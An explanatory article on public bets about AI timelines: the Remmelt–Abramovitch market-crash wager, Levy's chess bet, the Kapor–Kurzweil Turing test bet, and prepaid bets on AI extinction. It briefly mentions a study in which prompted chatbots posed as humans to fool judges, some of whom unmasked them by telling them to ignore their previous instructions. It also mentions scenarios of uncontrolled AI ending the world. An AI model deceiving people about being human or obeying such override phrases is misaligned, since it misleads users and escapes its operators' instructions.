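# Public bets on AI timelines: how agreed criteria and trust between the parties make them work

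## How a public forecasting bet works: the wager on an AI market crash

A public forecasting bet is a wager on a future event in which the parties publish their names, stakes and terms when they make it. Since about 2017, an informal group of researchers, writers and traders has used such bets to argue about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. The bets are often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though bettors have to define it again for each bet. Other bets are about exam scores, economic growth or how well AI companies do.

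People who disagree about AI timelines can go on disagreeing for years, because words such as "soon", "transformative" and "crash" can be interpreted to fit whatever happens. To bet, they have to agree on what would have to happen, and by what date, for one of them to owe the other money, which is harder than it sounds. Collecting can be hard too, since there is no bookmaker and the parties often have little assurance of payment beyond each other's word.

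In May 2025 Remmelt, who wants AI companies restricted, and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster, announced a bet on whether the market for AI would crash by the end of 2026. The bet makes a good first case because its terms are short, both men explained their reasons, and well before the deadline one of them said he had come to expect to lose.

### The parts of a bet and the arithmetic

A bet starts with a deadline and a proposition, which is a statement that will turn out true or false. Each party puts up a stake, which is what it pays if it loses, and the ratio between the stakes gives the odds. The resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide who has won. Turning a vague claim into conditions anyone can check takes most of the effort, and bettors call this operationalisation. The parties may also name an arbiter, a person or panel who rules on the result if they disagree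 or the criteria need judgment.

Then somebody has to pay. The parties can use escrow, where a third party holds both stakes until the result is in, or they can trust each other, in which case each carries counterparty risk: the chance that the loser will not or cannot pay. (In a few bets one side pays at the start, which moves that risk around.)

Suppose one party backs the event with a stake of A, and the other opposes it with a stake of B. The bet is fair, in the sense that neither side expects to gain, at exactly one probability:

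implied probability = A / (A + B)

Equal stakes imply a probability of one half, and one dollar on the event against four dollars on the other side implies one fifth. The backer, whose own probability for the event is p, wins the opponent's stake B with probability p and otherwise loses their own stake A. The backer's expected gain is therefore p × B − (1 − p) × A, or (A + B) × (p − q), where q is the probability implied by the stakes. The opponent's expected gain is (A + B) × (q − r), where r is the opponent's own probability for the event.

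A bet looks attractive to both sides when the implied probability falls between their beliefs. They can't both be right that the bet favors them, since one side's gain is the other's loss. Accepting a bet also reveals less about a person's beliefs than people tend to assume. Someone who backs an event at an implied 20% probably thinks it is more likely than that, but their actual estimate could be 25% or 90%.

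### Why forecasters bet in public

One reason to bet publicly is that writing down what would count as losing may show two people that they meant different things, or that one of them meant nothing very definite. A public bet also leaves a dated record that neither can revise later. Some bettors expect to profit from a person they think is wrong. Others want a hedge, a bet that pays out when they will most need the money. Still others want to penalize error, the motive that has drawn the most argument.

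The economist Alex Tabarrok coined a slogan for that motive in November 2012, days before the US presidential election between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. Nate Silver, who ran a statistical election blog at the *New York Times*, put Obama's chance of winning at 80.9%. Joe Scarborough, a television host and former Republican congressman, insisted that the race was a toss-up and that anyone who thought otherwise was a joke. *Score This One for Nate Silver* (Rieder, 2012) reports that Silver responded on Twitter by proposing a bet in which Scarborough would give $1,000 to the American Red Cross if Obama won, and Silver would give the same if Romney did.

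The even stakes were well chosen because they imply a probability of one half, which was Scarborough's stated view. On that view, he and Silver were equally likely to have to donate $1,000, whereas Silver put the chance that Scarborough would be the donor at about four in five.

Margaret Sullivan, the newspaper's public editor, called the wager inappropriate for a *Times* journalist and thought it would help critics who painted Silver as a partisan trying to sway the result. The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet* shows that she still accepted his statistical point that a close popular vote does not mean an even chance of winning. Silver told her that the offer was "half playful and half serious" and that he stood to gain nothing, since the money would go to charity.

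Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that a properly structured bet would prove Silver was disinterested. Silver should have been willing to take either side at the odds his model implied, then between 3 and 4 to 1, and a coin toss could have chosen his side. Tabarrok wanted the *Times* to go further and bet part of Silver's salary at those odds on a randomly chosen side, without telling him which side until after the election. Silver would then have no reason to care who won and a strong reason to get the probabilities right.

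The slogan assumes that betting costs insincere pundits more than sincere ones. Suppose a pundit calls the race a toss-up on air but privately gives Romney one chance in five. That pundit would expect to lose $600 on average by betting $1,000 on Romney at even odds, while a pundit who sincerely believes the race is a toss-up would expect to lose nothing. Willingness to bet is therefore some evidence of sincerity. How much evidence depends on the sum, and $600 is probably not much to a television host.

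Tabarrok's defence has two problems. First, Silver's actual offer was an even-money bet on Obama, which gave him a small stake in an Obama victory, so Sullivan's worry about appearances has more force against that offer than against the one Tabarrok designed. (Rieder's answer is that Silver's reputation already depended on his forecasts, and that backing a prediction with cash is no more partisan than making it.) Second, if a coin picks Silver's side, as in the salary scheme, his average gain is zero whatever probability he publishes, because an error that hurts him on heads helps him on tails. Accuracy would only narrow the spread of his possible gains and losses, which matters only to someone who dislikes risk. For a wrong probability to lose him money on average, an opponent has to choose the side, as happens when a forecaster posts odds in public and lets anyone take either side.

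It is unclear whether Silver and Scarborough had a bet. According to HuffPost (2012), Scarborough proposed that both men simply donate, Silver doubled the stake to $2,000, and Scarborough later agreed to give $1,000 after a reader offered to match it. Nearly three weeks later, HuffPost (2012) wrote that Scarborough had lost the bet and that he said a donation had gone to Hurricane Sandy relief in Silver's name. But according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Silver mettle*, Scarborough refused the bet and Silver gave $1,000 to charity. The same-day report contains an offer, a counter-offer and a raise but no acceptance, so the magazine's version looks closer to the truth.

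The wider dispute is about whether anyone has a duty to bet. Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, feared that such a duty would become a tax upon ideas. Bryan Caplan, an economist who thinks scholars should be ashamed not to bet on their views, replied at Econlib and partly agreed. He first thought the tax would fall on false ideas, then that it would fall on thinking out loud. He settled on a view between the two, that it falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. Cowen also asked whether commentators should publish their investment portfolios instead, since those are their real bets. Caplan objected that a portfolio is a bet on a narrow range of questions, tightly bundled together. That seems right, and it explains why someone with a brokerage account might still want a private wager, since a share price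 also depends on interest rates, tariffs and much else besides the question the forecaster cares about.

Most of this discussion treats betting as a way to discipline other people. In Discover's *Nate Silver will tax your crap*, a blogger who had bet on the same election wrote that betting also guards against one's own bullshit.

### What a bettor commits to

A bet is also a commitment device in the broad sense of an arrangement that penalizes people for going back on their word. Economists often use the term more narrowly, for arrangements people make to control their own future behavior. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, give the example of a runner who signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks during a ten-mile training session, because she doesn't trust herself to keep running after the first few miles.

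Bryan and colleagues' strict definition of a commitment device requires that the risk come from the person's own future behaviour and that the arrangement have no strategic purpose towards others. Most public bets fail the second condition, because bettors want to persuade readers, test an opponent or win money. Their distinction between hard commitments, which carry an economic penalty, and soft ones, which carry only a psychological penalty, fits public bets better. A public bet has elements of both, since the bettor stakes money and would be embarrassed to back out in front of readers.

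In a public bet, the bettor commits to a probability on a given date, or at least to one side of the probability implied by the odds that day. Those odds stay fixed even if the bettor later changes their mind. The bettor also commits to a definition of being wrong, and so can't say afterwards that some other event was the one that mattered. At a known time, readers can compare the criteria with the facts and see whether the loser pays.

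A person can honour some of these commitments and regret others. Remmelt did roughly that.

### From an open offer to written terms

Remmelt began with an open offer of a one-year bet. If the AI market crashed, the taker would pay him $25,000. If it didn't, he would pay the taker $3,125. He described the odds as 1 to 7, which implies a 12.5% chance of a crash. But his stake was one eighth of the taker's, so the odds were actually 1 to 8, which implies an 11.1% chance and is slightly worse for the taker. At 1 to 7, he would have had to stake $3,571.

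Readers asked why someone who expected a crash would offer such poor odds. One thought they amounted to a bullish position, since the chance of a general market crash alone was surely higher than one in seven. Remmelt said he wanted to profit. Elsewhere he had guessed a 40% chance of an AI crash that year, although he had no precise criteria in mind and expected to lower the figure once somebody applied a few measures. A second reader defended him, arguing that a bettor has no reason to offer better odds than the other side needs in order to accept. A third replied that this only works for a bookmaker with no competitors. Both points seem fair, and an opening offer is therefore a poor guide to what its maker believes.

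Others objected to the whole arrangement. One wrote that there were better ways to bet on AI company valuations, and that it was foolish to take a stranger's word on the internet for this much money. Remmelt had considered the risk that the taker wouldn't pay. He asked for some proof that the taker had $25,000 in cash, but added that a statement about a well-paid job and savings might be enough.

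Remmelt was also open about not knowing how to define a crash. He asked whether it should mean a 40% slump in venture capital for AI start-ups, a 30% slump in subscriptions to language models, or data-centre operators being unable to cover their debts. He even suggested letting readers decide by majority vote. One commenter proposed comparing AI with the rest of the economy, so that an ordinary recession wouldn't count. Remmelt saw no need, because he cared about whether the AI companies would be weak enough to restrict, whatever had weakened them. The commenter conceded the point. The right definition depends partly on what the bettor wants from the bet, and someone trying to prove a theory about the economics of AI would have needed the comparison.

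Abramovitch told Remmelt that he thought he was wrong and offered to operationalise a bet. They agreed that Remmelt would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026 and that Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if there was one. A crash meant that at least two of these three conditions held:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or for 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or for 2026 is below $400 million.
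- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the fourth quarter of 2026.

The two men also named their sources of evidence: company statements or credible reporting for OpenAI and Anthropic, which make AI models, and Nvidia's own accounts for Nvidia, which makes the chips that run them. They anticipated that Nvidia might rename the revenue category and agreed that the same items would still count. The published terms name no arbiter. They are also slightly ambiguous about dates, because Nvidia's financial year runs ahead of the calendar year. Nvidia calls the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025 the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (NVIDIA, 2025), so "Q4 2026" could mean the three months to January 2026 or the three months to December 2026, which could have caused a dispute if the result had been closer.

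### Why both expected to gain

Remmelt's stake is $5,000 of the $30,000 total, so the implied probability of a crash is 5,000 / 30,000, or 16.67%. Each percentage point between a party's own belief and 16.67% is worth $300 in expected value to that party.

Remmelt put his chance of winning at roughly a quarter, so his expected gain was 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000, or $2,500. Abramovitch put the chance of a crash at about 4%, so his was 0.96 × $5,000 − 0.04 × $25,000, or $3,800. Abramovitch had to be able to pay $25,000 at any point over about nineteen months, so his expected gain was about 15% of the money at risk. That is a decent return, but well short of the "near free money" Remmelt had advertised in his first offer. One reader of that offer noted that the loser of a bet is left with nothing, whereas an investor who buys shares before a fall still owns something afterwards.

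The two men disagreed less than one would expect from the odds. Both thought AI would develop more gradually than people forecasting AGI in 2027 did. Abramovitch expected the companies to stay on course, because AI products had found paying users and would keep improving. He thought that if he lost, it would most likely be because of something unusual, such as fraud or internal turmoil bringing down one of the firms. Remmelt expected a crash by 2029 because he thought the companies were spending too much on data centres to run products that were becoming commodities, with rivals pushing prices down.

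Abramovitch and Remmelt differed more in their motives than in their forecasts. Abramovitch wanted to profit and would probably donate his winnings. Remmelt called the bet a hedge. If the market crashed, he would give the $25,000 to someone who could organise communities against the weakened AI companies.

Later Remmelt cut his estimate again, to one in eight. At that probability, his expected loss on the bet was $1,250 (0.125 × $25,000 − 0.875 × $5,000 = −$1,250). He openly acknowledged that the bet now favored Abramovitch, said Abramovitch had thought the terms through carefully, and said he was "naturally sticking to the commitment".

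At a one-in-eight chance of a crash, Remmelt's bet would lose money on average, but it could still make sense as a hedge. It breaks even if a dollar in a crash is worth 1.4 times as much to him as a dollar otherwise. He may well have valued it higher than that, since he thought organisers could achieve far more against weakened companies. Staying in the bet therefore shows his commitment less clearly than it first seems to. His public admission is more impressive, because he could have kept quiet.

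### Revenue criteria for an investment crash

Remmelt's estimate fell from 40% for a crash he had not defined to 25% for the written terms, and then to 12.5%. The 40% covered only 2025, while the bet ran to the end of 2026, so the fall is steeper than it looks. Some of it reflects news, since the companies' revenues had been growing. I think most readers of the terms would conclude that much of it comes from the criteria.

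When they announced the bet, Remmelt thought a crash would most plausibly happen because investors stopped funding the losses, while customers mostly kept paying their $20 or so a month. In that scenario, OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues would stay above their thresholds. Nvidia might suffer badly, because its data-centre sales are other companies' capital spending, but meeting one of the three conditions would not be enough to win the bet. Remmelt would have owed Abramovitch $5,000 despite being right about the crash.

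Remmelt had anticipated this problem. In the discussion of his first offer, he named two indicators of a real crash: customers cutting their subscriptions, and private investors cutting or cancelling their funding. Of these, only customer spending was included in the conditions on OpenAI and Anthropic. The two men explained that they had picked prominent companies with public and verifiable revenue reporting, and admitted that a crash is hard to define in measurable terms because many measures can move for other reasons. Private funding rounds would have been harder to score. Outsiders could check the resulting bet, but it tested Remmelt's main prediction rather badly.

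The thresholds were also very low. A user of the prediction-market site Manifold wrote a different definition for the market *AI bubble pops in 2026*. It resolves "yes" if the shares of seven large technology companies undergo a sustained fall of 20% or more over three months, or if the Nasdaq-100 index falls 15% and major financial media attribute the fall to an AI bubble. That market could resolve "yes" after a slump in valuations that the revenue criteria would miss, though the second condition requires someone to judge what the media meant.

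### The result and the request for payment

Figures for the three companies now cover all of 2025 and much of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) give Anthropic's figures from its filing for a stock-market listing. Nvidia published its 2025 figures, and Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) covers its latest quarter. Lee Bousfield, a commenter on the bet, collected press and company figures for OpenAI early in 2026.

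| Measure | Crash threshold | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, annual revenue | below $1.6 billion | $13.1 billion | at least $3.3 billion by end of February (estimate) |
| Anthropic, annual revenue | below $0.4 billion | $4.59 billion | $33.24 billion in nine months |
| Nvidia, quarterly data-centre revenue | below $8.5 billion | $51.2 billion (quarter to October) | $107.6 billion (quarter to October) |

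None of the measures came close to its crash threshold. After 2025, annual revenue could have fallen by 90% at Anthropic and 87% at OpenAI and still stayed above the threshold for each company. Nvidia's data-centre business would have had to shrink by about 83% from its October 2025 level. Abramovitch could have won even after a crash that was severe by any ordinary standard, so his win is weak evidence about whether milder crashes were likely.

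The Anthropic threshold looks more reasonable when compared with the company's 2024 revenue of $386 million. But by January 2025 its revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to the company figure that Bousfield cites. Even with no growth, it would have passed $400 million before the end of May, the month in which the two men announced the bet. It actually made $1,163 million in the first half of the year. The terms gave Remmelt two years in which Anthropic might fall short, but when he agreed to them, the company was already almost certain to pass the threshold in the first.

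Bousfield noticed that the bet was already decided. Revenue accumulates over the year, so once OpenAI and Anthropic had earned more than their thresholds for 2026, no later disaster could bring their annual totals back down. On cautious assumptions, both had done so by the end of February. Nvidia could still miss its threshold, but a crash required at least two of the three companies to miss theirs. Bousfield wrote that Abramovitch would win even if a solar storm knocked out all electronics for the rest of the year.

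Abramovitch agreed. He said he had reached the same conclusion about a month earlier, had asked Remmelt for payment, and would happily make a similar bet again. Remmelt's wider forecast of a crash by 2029 is still unresolved.

It is not publicly known whether Remmelt has paid. In the exchange under the bet, Abramovitch asks for the money, but he doesn't confirm receiving it and Remmelt doesn't reply about it. This shouldn't count against Remmelt, because he had promised to keep to the bet, the two may have settled in private, and, read literally, the terms make the $5,000 due only when 2026 ends without a crash.

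## Early bets on machine intelligence: Levy's chess bet and the Kapor–Kurzweil Turing test bet

People were betting on machine intelligence decades before Remmelt and Abramovitch, sometimes on much looser terms. In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, attended an AI workshop in Edinburgh. At a party there, he won a friendly game against John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and leading AI researcher. McCarthy said that a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500 that he was wrong. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) recounts that the host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

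Levy was earning £895 a year. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he says that he chose the £500 figure arbitrarily and was certain he would win. He then looked for more takers. Seymour Papert, another AI researcher, wanted to bet on five years instead of ten. Levy thought that would be unfair to Papert, so Papert took £250 on the original terms. Ed Kozdrowicki, who worked on a chess program, took another £250. In about 1974 Michie doubled his own share to £500, bringing the total to £1,250, and added a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had helped to develop.

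The parties only shook hands and agreed on a date, the end of August 1978. Levy doesn't recall a written document, and he wasn't sure how much McCarthy knew about the people who joined later.

### Why a chess match was easy to score

The deciding match began in Toronto on 26 August 1978, a few days before the bet expired. Levy's opponent was Chess 4.7, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin that ran on a mainframe in Minneapolis. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978*, Levy drew the first game, won the next two, lost the fourth and won the fifth. That put him ahead 3½–1½ and decided the match, so there was no sixth game.

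The rules of chess determine who has won a game, so nobody had to judge whether Chess 4.7 was intelligent or understood chess. Both sides had agreed on those rules long before anyone thought of betting. McCarthy and Levy therefore avoided nearly all the work that Remmelt and Abramovitch had to do to define a market crash in terms that could be checked.

One question still to settle was whether a computer was really making the moves. At the first world computer chess championship, in 1974, the Soviet team relayed its moves by telephone from Moscow, and some competitors worried that it might have a grandmaster in the room. Levy arranged for an employee of a British computer company to watch from the room in Moscow.

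The other was what counted as beating Levy. As he remembers it, McCarthy told Michie that the bet was about whether a program could beat Levy at chess, which could mean a single game. Chess 4.7 did win a game, but Levy was comfortably ahead by then and had chosen a sharp, risky opening as an experiment, so he evidently took the bet to be about a match. Nothing was in writing, so a less friendly opponent might have argued that the one win settled the bet.

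The bet was also narrower than McCarthy's forecast of progress in chess programs, because it tested whether a program could beat one particular man who had spent years studying such programs' weaknesses. Levy played slow moves whose purpose lay further ahead than the program could search. He judged Chess 4.7 to be at least 200 rating points weaker than he was. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 200-point advantage scores about 76% of the points on average. Levy scored 70%, roughly what that gap predicts.

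McCarthy was right that a program would beat Levy, but it happened later than he predicted. According to Chess Programming Wiki, Levy lost 0–4 to the program Deep Thought in 1989, by which time he had not played serious chess for more than ten years.

### The Turing test and the case for each side

General intelligence has no test as clear-cut as checkmate. The best-known substitute is the test the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably pick it out.

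In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, bet on that test. Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002) states Kapor's prediction: "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." The combined stakes of $20,000 go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Despite the words "by 2029", the detailed terms give Kurzweil until the end of that year.

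Kapor argued that a machine without a body, senses or emotions can't talk convincingly about human experience. He thought most of what people know about that experience is tacit, so a computer could not learn it from any number of books. He concluded that a smart judge determined to expose the machine would succeed.

Kurzweil based his case on exponential growth in computing power and brain scanning. He expected engineers to work out how each region of the brain operates, rebuild those regions in software, and educate the resulting system by having it read all human literature. He thought no simpler set of tricks would pass a properly designed test.

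The language models that later made passing the test look plausible don't fit either man's account very well. They learned largely from text, which Kapor thought would be hopeless, but their developers didn't reverse-engineer the brain first. If one of them passes, Kurzweil will win the bet with much of his reasoning unconfirmed, because a bet on whether something happens can't show who had the better theory of how it would happen.

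### The rules of the Kapor–Kurzweil bet

Turing left many details of his test open, and Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the ones he and Kapor agreed on. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their designees, take two of the seats and choose a third member to represent the middle ground. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, the non-profit that runs Long Bets, chooses the third member. If either man is unavailable, the foundation also fills his seat with someone who shares his views as far as possible.

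The committee appoints three judges and three "human foils", the people the computer competes against. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews the four candidates (the computer and the three foils) by text for two hours each. Each trial therefore has 24 hours of interviews, and a full session has at least three trials. The candidates may invent their life stories.

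To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- **Verdicts.** Each judge says whether each candidate is human or machine. At least two of the three judges must take the computer for a human.
- **Ranking.** Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

The ranking guards against generous judges. A judge who called everyone human would give the computer a favorable verdict, but would still have to say who seemed least human.

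These rules are careful, but they don't say how many trials the computer has to pass, which could decide the bet. They define passing by one set of interviews and votes, yet they require at least three such trials in a session.

Suppose the machine imitates a person perfectly, so the judges rank the four candidates independently and at random. At least two candidates always meet the ranking condition, and ties raise the average to 2.25. The machine's chance of meeting the condition in one trial is therefore 2.25 / 4, or about 56%. Over three trials, it has a 92% chance of meeting the condition at least once, a 59% chance of meeting it at least twice, and an 18% chance of meeting it every time. The judges' verdicts can only lower these figures. If the committee required the machine to pass all three trials, even a perfect imitation would probably fail.

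The committee can fill in missing details, and Kapor and Kurzweil can agree to change any rules that prove inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to Turing's intent. They may need to change the definition of a human, which is someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, including by an external computer. This was probably meant to exclude cyborgs and people who cheat, but read strictly, it might now also prevent regular chatbot users from serving as judges or foils.

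Kurzweil or any committee member can call a Turing test session before 2029 by paying for it or raising the money, although Long Now doesn't have to run more than two before the final one.

### What Long Bets solves and what it costs

Levy had to trust four people to pay him, two of them ten years after a conversation at a party. Kapor and Kurzweil do not have to trust each other to pay, because Long Bets requires both sides to donate their full stakes to the Long Now Foundation at the start. The foundation invests the money and eventually gives it to the winner's chosen charity. This works much like escrow, except that neither bettor can get the money back.

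The arrangement ensures that the bet is paid even if the loser refuses to pay, goes broke or dies. The foundation decides who won unless both bettors are alive and agree on the result. Bettors must use their real names and publish their arguments. Sending the winnings to charity keeps the scheme from violating American laws against private gambling.

The bettors still need some trust, but now they place it in the Long Now Foundation rather than in each other. The foundation admits that it can't legally guarantee payment to the winner's charity, but says it has every reason to pay because the public is watching.

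Every Long Bet is made at even odds, which implies a probability of 50%. Remmelt thought the chance of a crash was about one in four, so he would have expected to lose if he had bet on one there. Bettors also can't win money for themselves, so a Long Bet couldn't have been the kind of hedge he wanted.

The foundation also keeps half of the investment growth as a fee. Kaufman (2019), in *Long Term Bets*, calculates that over 30 years, with 2% inflation and a 4% real return, the fee takes 41% of the final sum. On the same assumptions, the $20,000 that Kapor and Kurzweil staked would grow to about $96,000 in 27 years, and the winner's charity would receive about $58,000 of it.

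Kaufman's *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019) asks how sure a bettor must be before a Long Bet raises more for their charity than simply giving the money to a charitable investment fund. One man's $10,000 would grow to about $48,000 in such a fund. Betting it gives a chance p of sending $58,000 to the charity instead, so the bet does better only if

p × 58,000 > 48,000

which means p has to exceed about 83%. And this is the favorable case, because it assumes that the foundation takes its half at the end. The published rules describe it as drawing off half the growth, which could mean every year. The pot would then grow at about 3% a year and reach only $44,000, so that even a bettor who was certain to win would do better to give the money away directly.

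In a reply to *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, a commenter who wrote the original Long Bets software objected that bettors are paying for a clear and visible test of opposing views, and that many are also happy to support Long Now. That is a fair answer for Kapor and Kurzweil, whose bet has brought them over two decades of publicity, but the price seems high for most people who trust each other. Kaufman mostly just agrees on terms and confirms them by email, and suggests a shared investment account when more money is at stake or there is less trust. Later AI bettors have often relied on each other's word too.

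### Claims that a machine has passed

In June 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a teenage boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil would have gained from agreeing, but in a statement reposted by Integral Options (2014) he complained of an era of premature announcements, and he published a transcript of his own conversation with the program to show how poor it was. *How hard should the Turing test be* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims. Kapor seems to have been equally comfortable with his side, as Kelly (2008), in *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, described him as willing to double, triple or quadruple the stakes.

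Jones and Bergen (2025) made a much better claim that March in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 students and 158 paid online workers. In each game, an interrogator held two text conversations at once, one with another participant and one with an AI system, for up to five minutes and then said which was the human. The analysis covers 1,023 games. Interrogators guessing at random would pick the machine as the human half the time.

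Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, significantly more often than they picked the real person. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 scored 56%, not significantly different from chance. Both models had instructions to play a shy, slangy 19-year-old who knows little about the world and mostly answers in fewer than five words. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36%. ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot included to check whether the interrogators were paying attention, scored 23%.

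Jones and Bergen had good grounds for saying that GPT-4.5 passed a standard version of the test. Five minutes is a figure that Turing himself mentioned. The bet is on a different version:

| | Kapor–Kurzweil bet | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Length of interview | two hours with each candidate | up to five minutes for both conversations together |
| Candidates | one computer and three people | one computer and one person |
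| Judges | three, chosen by the bet's committee | students and online workers, assigned at random |
| Human foils | three, chosen by the committee | other participants |
| Judgment | human or machine for each candidate, plus a ranking of all four | which of the two is human |
| Pass mark | two of three judges fooled, and a high enough median rank | picked as human not significantly less than half the time |

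The study met the basic conditions, since the conversations were in text and the machine could lie about itself. But it met none of the conditions in the table, and nobody had arranged it as a session under the bet, so it could not have decided the result.

The length of the interviews probably matters most. The median game contained eight messages. A machine posing as a teenager who gives four-word answers and claims to know very little can plausibly get through eight messages, but two hours of such answers would seem strange, and the machine would have to keep its invented life consistent throughout. Jones and Bergen suggest that longer tests might be more demanding, and cite Kurzweil and Kapor's version as one possible variation.

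The judges could matter nearly as much. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or tried a known trick such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. Kapor has a seat on the committee and an incentive to look for judges who would spend two hours using these tactics. It isn't clear that expertise would help them, since across the two groups, interrogators who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at spotting the machine.

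### What forecasters expect

Forecasters have mostly sided with Kurzweil. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question about this bet on the public forecasting site Metaculus, stood at 85% in September 2025, with 524 participants. The Manifold market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor* was lower, at 60% in July 2025. It resolves only when Long Now announces a winner, so traders had to consider whether someone would organise a proper session as well as whether a machine could pass one. That may explain part of the difference, though Metaculus forecasters should also have considered whether the session would take place.

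Another forecast on Metaculus makes the 85% look rather high. A smaller group of 174 forecasters gave a median date of April 2029 for an AI first passing a "long, informed, adversarial Turing test", which puts only a little more than half of the probability before the bet's deadline. The bet's test, two hours with a judge picked partly by Kapor, seems to fit that description. Either the larger group expects the bet's judges to be easier to fool than those in a test of that kind, or the two groups disagree.

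## Bets on the end of the world, paid in advance

Kapor and Kurzweil disagree about what a machine will be able to do by the end of 2029, but both assume people will still be around to pay. Some forecasters don't assume that. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no use for winnings paid afterwards, and someone who expects AI to do nearly all the world's work may think money will buy little that matters by then.

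The formula for a backer's expected gain, p × B − (1 − p) × A, treats a dollar as equally valuable whichever side wins. Let v be the value of a dollar if the event happens, compared with a dollar if it doesn't. The expected gain becomes

p × v × B − (1 − p) × A

For human extinction, v is zero. The pessimist then expects to lose at any odds, even with p at 99%, so refusing such a bet is no sign of insincerity. (For Remmelt, who wanted a hedge, v was greater than one.)

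### The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet that gets round this problem. His opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher who fears that advanced AI will destroy humanity. As Caplan (2017) sets out the terms, the optimist pays first:

1. Caplan pays Yudkowsky $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky can spend it at once.
2. If AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes nothing.
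3. Otherwise he pays Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation since 2017.

Yudkowsky therefore gets the money while he can still use it. Each man stands to lose $100 in real terms, so the implied probability is one half if we ignore interest, though interest matters a great deal over thirteen years.

The resolution criteria are simple. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth. Yudkowsky would therefore owe $200 even after a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, though he could pay only if he and a payment system survived.

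Under other clauses, Caplan would win if somebody deliberately ended the world with an AI they controlled, but Yudkowsky would win if they had only built the AI and turned it loose. Neither man could collect in either case, so these clauses only make the prediction more exact. The clauses that could affect payment provide a substitute inflation index if the official one becomes unusable, and make Yudkowsky's main heir responsible for the debt if they inherit more than $200 from him.

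This is the best-known bet on AI extinction, but it is poor evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning his. He proposed the wager partly as a joke, to use Caplan's luck to keep the world going, and warned that it didn't necessarily reflect a strong view. But he added that survival until 2030 seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

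Another reader described a bet with Yudkowsky that would test his beliefs more directly. The reader said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built a superintelligent AI without human-friendly goals and the world survived. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky would expect to gain from the bet only if he put the chance of that outcome below 1%. The reader would also be able to collect his winnings, because the bet pays him only if the world survives.

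### Four prepaid bets as loans

The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's announcement how this differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage either if the world ended. His own answer was that two prominent intellectuals were putting predictions on record. But the comparison is worth taking literally, because a prepaid bet has an interest rate:

real annual rate = (repayment / payment)^(1 / years) − 1

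Caplan's $100 doubles in just under thirteen years, a return of 5.5% a year above inflation. He made the same calculation and said he saw the wager primarily as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has since taken the pessimist's side twice. In 2024 he thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to cause doom if it came. Vasco Grilo, a donor who had moved from AI safety towards animal welfare, estimated the annual risk of human extinction at one in ten million. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028.

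The cause of death doesn't matter in that bet, whereas Yudkowsky's terms require AI to be the cause. The two men also used the American consumer price index to adjust a debt in euros, so the repayment keeps its real value only roughly. Grilo counts the loan as lasting 3.67 years, which makes the interest rate about 21%.

Colbourn's second bet is with Caplan. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he paid Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan describes these as the terms Yudkowsky accepted, and the money doubles in both bets. But Colbourn's bet runs for less than four years, while Yudkowsky's runs for nearly thirteen, so Colbourn is paying between 19% and 21% a year, depending on when in early 2026 the loan began. At Yudkowsky's annual rate, he would have owed a little over $300.

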